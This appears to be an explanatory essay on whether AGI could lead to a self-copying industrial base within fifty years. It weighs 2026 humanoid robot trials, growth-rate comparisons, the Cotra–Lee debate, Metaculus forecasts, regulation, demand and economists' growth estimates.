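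In factory trials in 2026, AI-controlled robots did simple, repetitive jobs. *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that AGIBOT robots inspected tablet computers on a commercial production line during a six-day live stream in June. According to AGIBOT (2026), the robots picked up parts, placed them precisely into equipment and returned the finished products. The company says they were integrated into the line within 36 hours, handled about 3,000 units a shift, and lost less than 4 per cent of their time to stoppages.

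The company chose the jobs and reported these figures itself, but the results are still progress on the scripted demonstrations of earlier years. The robots had run for just over 64 hours in total, which is too short to show much about wear. A robot working around the clock would pass 8,000 hours in its first year. The jobs also involve moving rigid objects between known places, which most industrial arms already do. IT之家 reports Counterpoint's view that factory and warehouse use was still at the proof-of-concept stage in the third quarter of 2026.

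Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, has problems with both training and hardware. Musk says Tesla lacks the kind of training data for Optimus that it has for cars, so it plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks and learn from the results. AGI that learned as quickly as a person would need far less practice, so those robots could go to work instead. The hands are still the hardest part to engineer, according to Teslarati. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) also lists reliability as a major problem, because the robots must work for long periods without frequent repairs.

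Musk's target is 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027. That would be about a million a year from one factory, roughly twenty times the 50,000 or so that Counterpoint Research expected companies worldwide to ship in 2026. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) notes that when production began in October, Tesla had not published a count of the robots it had made. The date deserves little weight because Tesla was late in reaching its target of 5,000 Model 3s a week, although it eventually made far more than that.

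### How much faster could machines expand?

Firms had to find and train workers, which slowed much of this growth. An industry may therefore be able to grow faster after AGI than the historical record suggests, though the difference would be smaller where progress depends on long hardware tests.

Suppose capable humanoids exist and the world makes 50,000 a year. Production would have to double eleven times to reach 100 million a year, at which point one year's output would meet Lee's lower figure for the number of robots needed. That would take less than seven years at the recent growth rate of humanoid shipments, eleven years at that of wartime aircraft production, and about 26 years at that of Chinese solar panels. At the growth rate of the stock of industrial robots, it would take about 75 years, but that slow growth reflects demand for machines that still need people around them.

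## What forecasters and critics expect after AGI

Few people have put odds on anything close to a self-copying manufacturing base. The nearest forecasts are for self-sufficient AI, Cotra's term for a population of AI systems that could maintain itself and keep growing if every human died. Such a population would need mines, chip plants, power stations and robots that run without people, so its industry would probably pass the test for a first copy. Cotra and Lee both gave odds for self-sufficient AI in their debate.

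Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, has two questions about more distant goals. *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* (will_aldred, 2024) is about a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. *Will a von Neumann probe be launched before 2050?* (Jgalt, 2020) is about a spacecraft that can build copies of itself from material it finds on its travels.

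| Event | Years counted from | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient AI (Cotra) | The debate | More likely than not within 10 years |
| Self-sufficient AI (Lee) | The debate | Under 10% within 20 years, 50% within 50, 10–20% never |
| Dyson swarm under construction after five years | AGI | 0.3% (46 forecasters, 9 November 2025) |
| Von Neumann probe launched before 2050 | Fixed calendar date | 10% (83 forecasters, 17 November 2025) |

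In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra puts the end of her ten years in early 2036 and says that self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years.

Lee is the more sceptical of the two, but his odds still favour the first-copy version of the fifty-year claim. He gives even odds that self-sufficient AI will exist within fifty years of the debate. If AGI arrives 15 years after the debate, the claim's fifty years end 65 years after the debate, so his odds for that longer period must be at least even. The same is true if AGI arrives later, as long as it comes before self-sufficient AI. Lee did not draw this conclusion himself, and he said it was hard to put a number on his view, so his median is only a rough guide.

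The two Metaculus figures are weak evidence for or against the fifty-year claim. Factories on Earth could copy themselves many times without anyone starting a Dyson swarm, and if no one had started one five years after AGI, 45 years would still remain. A von Neumann probe has to cross space as well as copy itself, and the deadline in that forecast is fixed regardless of when AGI arrives. If AGI arrived in 2045, the forecast would cover only five of the fifty years.

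In a more useful Metaculus question, listed beside will_aldred's, 28 forecasters expected humanity to use 422,000 terawatt-hours of energy a year five years after AGI, within a range of 243,000 to 967,000. The world now uses about 158,000. If all the growth came after AGI, energy use would double every three and a half years. That is much slower than the yearly doubling Binder predicts, but in his model electricity first takes between two and seven years to double, so it might be hard to tell five years after AGI whether he was right.

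Many robotics engineers doubt that robots will replace people soon. Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* describes a conference debate in China on whether humanoid robots would replace most human workers by 2050. The vast majority of the audience voted no before the debate, and even more did afterward. Kenneth Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist who also voted no, says that robots can do backflips but don't come close to human dexterity. The debate question also has a fixed date and covers every kind of work, including jobs that a self-copying base doesn't need.

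### What divides Cotra and Lee

Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extend the trend if everyone agreed that robots had good enough bodies and that production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably as production grows, but he thinks reliability is much harder to forecast. His example is Waymo, whose self-driving software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years ago, though nobody could work out from that how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent.

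Lee accepts that an AI with only a thousand robots could cope if each broke down once a week, but he thinks a whole civilisation would need far too many robots to cope with that rate. However, the time each repair takes matters as much as the number of robots. Weekly breakdowns use up about 1 per cent of the robots' working time if another robot can fix each fault in two hours, but nearly a quarter if each repair takes forty hours, including making the new part. Lee's worry is therefore strongest for faults that can't be fixed without returning the robot to the factory.

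He also suspects that steel and plastic may never match some abilities of the human body, such as healing a cut finger. Aircraft outperform birds in some ways, but nobody can build a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can also land on a branch. If robots need a different kind of technology, developing it could take decades. But an industry that makes its own robots can replace a worn finger rather than heal it.

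The two disagree about how much would be gained by automating chip plants. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that running the plants without people would be hugely profitable. Lee wasn't sure, because he expects machines already do most of the routine work. The remaining workers have rare knowledge of how to fix the machines, and moving that knowledge from Taiwan may be the hardest part of building plants in America. Cotra expects demand for AI chips to exceed TSMC's production, which would push companies to build more plants.

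If Lee is right about the knowledge, automation becomes more valuable, because an AI that has learned it can work in every new plant at once. Teaching the first AI is the hard part, since much of the knowledge isn't in any textbook.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the work of the many suppliers further upstream, because she thinks robotics will develop as software did. Specialised programs first automated arithmetic and chess, and later AI systems learned coding, essay writing and conversation together from very broad training.

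Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people it would take to do the last few per cent of the work. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough to support millions of robots, while Lee thinks it would take many more because the remaining jobs are spread all over the world. They agree that this stage, with people still doing a small share of the work, would come before full self-sufficiency. Lee thinks AI could run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more earlier, though he hopes people would refuse.

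Cotra and Lee largely agree on what evidence would change their minds. Cotra would like to see a graph of how fast robot hands are improving and a count of how many people the AI industry still depends on, which she guesses is tens of millions. Lee would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots. He says rapid growth in their numbers would be a sign that he is wrong, even if their hands were poor, because engineers could redesign other machines with bigger knobs.

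The recent surge in humanoid shipments is some evidence against his view. But few of those robots do factory work, and nobody has published enough repair records to show how long they last.

### Forecasting one technology at a time

In July 2026 Epoch AI argued that people who forecast the effects of advanced AI have studied how capable AI might become, but rarely how hard particular technologies are to build. Cotra, for example, has argued that a vast population of superhuman AI agents could develop nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI could improve that quickly once it automates AI research. But whether the spacecraft would follow so soon depends on how hard they are to build, which almost nobody has worked out.

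Epoch AI proposes a method with three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. State what the AI can do, including how many AI workers there are, how fast they work and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

For a self-copying base, the first step might be to describe a group of factories that makes everything down to its own chips. The second might be to assume ten million AI workers at human speed and 50,000 humanoid robots. The third would be to draw up the parts list that the NASA team never made and estimate how long each part takes to design, test and produce. Changing the number of robots would then show whether more of them would help, or whether most of the time goes on tests that can't be shortened. Binder's study of solar power, Epoch AI's one public example of this kind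 of work, assumes abundant robot labour, so it can't show how long the robots would take to become available.

One objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI replies that the method can start with AI that merely matches human experts. If a billion such AIs could develop a technology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. The argument can't rule a technology out, though, because a smarter AI might still close the production loop within fifty years even if human-level AI could not.

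### Would governments allow it?

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine arguments against expecting economic growth of more than 30 per cent a year. They judged it unlikely that regulation would prevent such growth. Governments can monitor AI training while it needs huge data centres, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing it takes. By two estimates for computer vision, the computing needed halves every 9 or 16 months. After ten years at those rates, the same result would take 180 to 10,000 times less computing.

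This reply matters less for the fifty-year claim, because limits on training would delay AGI and the fifty years would start later. After AGI, the relevant rules are those for robots, mines and power plants, which are much harder to hide than a computer program.

Erdil and Besiroglu also cite England's attempt, from the 1780s to the 1840s, to stop skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and the government eventually repealed the laws. But a chip plant is harder to smuggle than a spinning machine. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so governments can control who gets them, at least until others learn to build them.

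Ordinary regulation would probably slow growth without stopping it. According to Moorhouse, Binder's estimate of roughly yearly doubling allows for heavy regulation. In his production tables, even a two-year delay for every building lowered the growth rate by less than half. But those calculations don't cover a ban or a landowner who refuses to sell.

Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the roughly 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so Erdil and Besiroglu see room for almost a hundredfold expansion. Land rights could stop growth long before that. Each doubling needs as much new land as industry already occupies. The first few doublings could use deserts and old industrial sites, but later ones would need farms and towns, where far more people would have reasons to object.

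Binder answers most of these objections by pointing to competition. If one American state bans the robots, he argues, the factories will move to a neighboring state. If the United States bans them and China does not, China will gain a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from building the factories, and Binder thinks at least one would allow them.

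Competition is a good reason to expect at least one country to build a self-copying industrial base, but a weaker reason to expect growth to continue to the material limit. Binder calculates that if economies double every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival. Forethought raises the possibility that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. Such a country could stop its rivals from growing and then slow its own growth, because no rival could catch up.

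The same lead might start a war, because a rival that expected to be outproduced four to one in two years would have a reason to attack now. If a base doubled every year, losing three-quarters of its machines would set it back only two years. Losing its only chip plant could set the base back much further, because its other machines could not quickly replace the plant. Fear of war would also encourage governments to build such bases sooner and to keep more than one of each critical plant.

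### How long could automation take?

Binder expects AGI to take a few years to spread through the economy. He calls this delay a "rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, which might be 2030 or 2050. That uncertainty doesn't matter here, because the fifty years start when AGI arrives. A few years would still be a small part of the fifty, but the delay could be much longer.

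Erdil and Besiroglu think full automation could take as long as 30 to 40 years from when AI first speeds up economic growth. They consider this one of the more convincing objections, especially if general-purpose robots prove hard to build. If AGI came at the start of such a period, only 10 to 20 of the 50 years would remain after full automation. Much of the growth would also come late, because the last jobs to be automated hold back all the others.

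People may also choose to keep some jobs, for instance because they don't trust AI to make important decisions alone. Suppose people keep a share f of all tasks, and AI makes labour for the rest practically free. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, output then rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0 it can't do so at all, and keeping one task in twenty limits the gain to twentyfold, as in Binder's simpler argument. With σ = 0.5, keeping one task in ten still allows a hundredfold gain.

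In a case that Erdil and Besiroglu consider unfavourable, people keep a quarter of tasks and σ is a third, which allows an eightfold gain. That gain would mean growth of 23 per cent a year if spread over ten years, but only about 4 per cent a year over fifty. Safety concerns alone could therefore turn an industrial explosion into a long boom. They think this is unlikely but cannot rule it out.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra is more optimistic about the AI industry itself. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay its automation by more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough. The industry is keen on new technology and sells relatively little that consumer regulators oversee, and AI companies could buy suppliers that were slow to automate or build replacements. Buying or replacing suppliers seems plausible for chip designers but less so for mines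 and power stations, which need permits from local governments.

### Who would buy the output?

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) list five conditions for GDP, the total value of what an economy produces, to grow by more than 10 per cent a year. Automation must be fast and cover the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on the things that machines make. Somebody must buy the output, and firms must invest to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much value. Finally, AI must automate research so that technology improves explosively. Moll and Imas doubt that all five will hold. Binder's calculation doesn't depend on the last condition, because it assumes no new technology, but it does depend on buyers and investors.

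Binder replies that bringing everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is enough demand for a little over three doublings. But people who have lost their wages to robots can't buy houses unless they own shares or the government gives them money. Chinese solar manufacturing shows that weak demand can stop an industry from growing even when its factories could make much more.

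In the fastest-growing economy, factories sell most of their output to other factories, so consumer demand matters less at first. Investors would still want to know who will eventually pay for the output. A government that wanted weapons or power could simply order its own factories to keep expanding. Weak demand is therefore a better argument against growth led by private firms than by states.

### Economists' forecasts

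Moll and Imas believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they think growth above 10 per cent a year is "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline. Moll has bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. Binder can more easily criticise the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add about 1 per cent to American GDP over a decade, because it essentially assumed that AI would stay at its 2023 level.

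Moll and Imas's forecast starts in September 2026, so it includes any wait for AGI. They say they will not argue about the economy in 2080 or 2100. If AGI arrived in 2030, the fifty years would end in 2080, so their forecast and the fifty-year claim could both be right. Growth of 4.7 per cent a year for fifty years would make an economy ten times as large. That is a little over three doublings, fewer than the five or six doublings of power use at which waste heat becomes a serious problem.

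GDP is also a poor measure of how fast machines multiply. Manufacturing makes up about a tenth of the American economy. If it grew by 27 per cent a year, enough to double in three years, while everything else grew by 2 per cent, total growth would start at only 4.5 per cent. That rate would rise as manufacturing's share of the economy grew, unless the prices of manufactured goods fell quickly. So for a year or two, GDP could match Moll and Imas's baseline while an industrial explosion was under way.

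### Possible or likely?

Binder's growth calculations assume full automation, so readers can learn "very little" from them about how likely an industrial explosion is, as Vasco Grilo commented when he reposted Moorhouse's interview. Binder gives reasons to expect the explosion, mainly profit and competition, but he doesn't estimate its probability.

Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance that AI will automate most work and cause growth above 30 per cent a year by 2100. They also report that in 2021 Tom Davidson, who worked on the Forethought note, tentatively put the chance at 30 per cent if sufficiently advanced AI is developed.

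Combining the objections into a single probability is hard because they may not be independent. Suppose four objections each have a 15 per cent chance of preventing explosive growth. If they are independent, the chance of explosive growth is 52 per cent. If all four depend on the same fact, such as how much the economy needs the tasks that people still do, they succeed or fail together, and the chance is 85 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that several of their objections are linked in this way. Their even odds of explosive growth also include the chance that AI does not automate most work this century, so the odds should be higher in a world that already has AGI.
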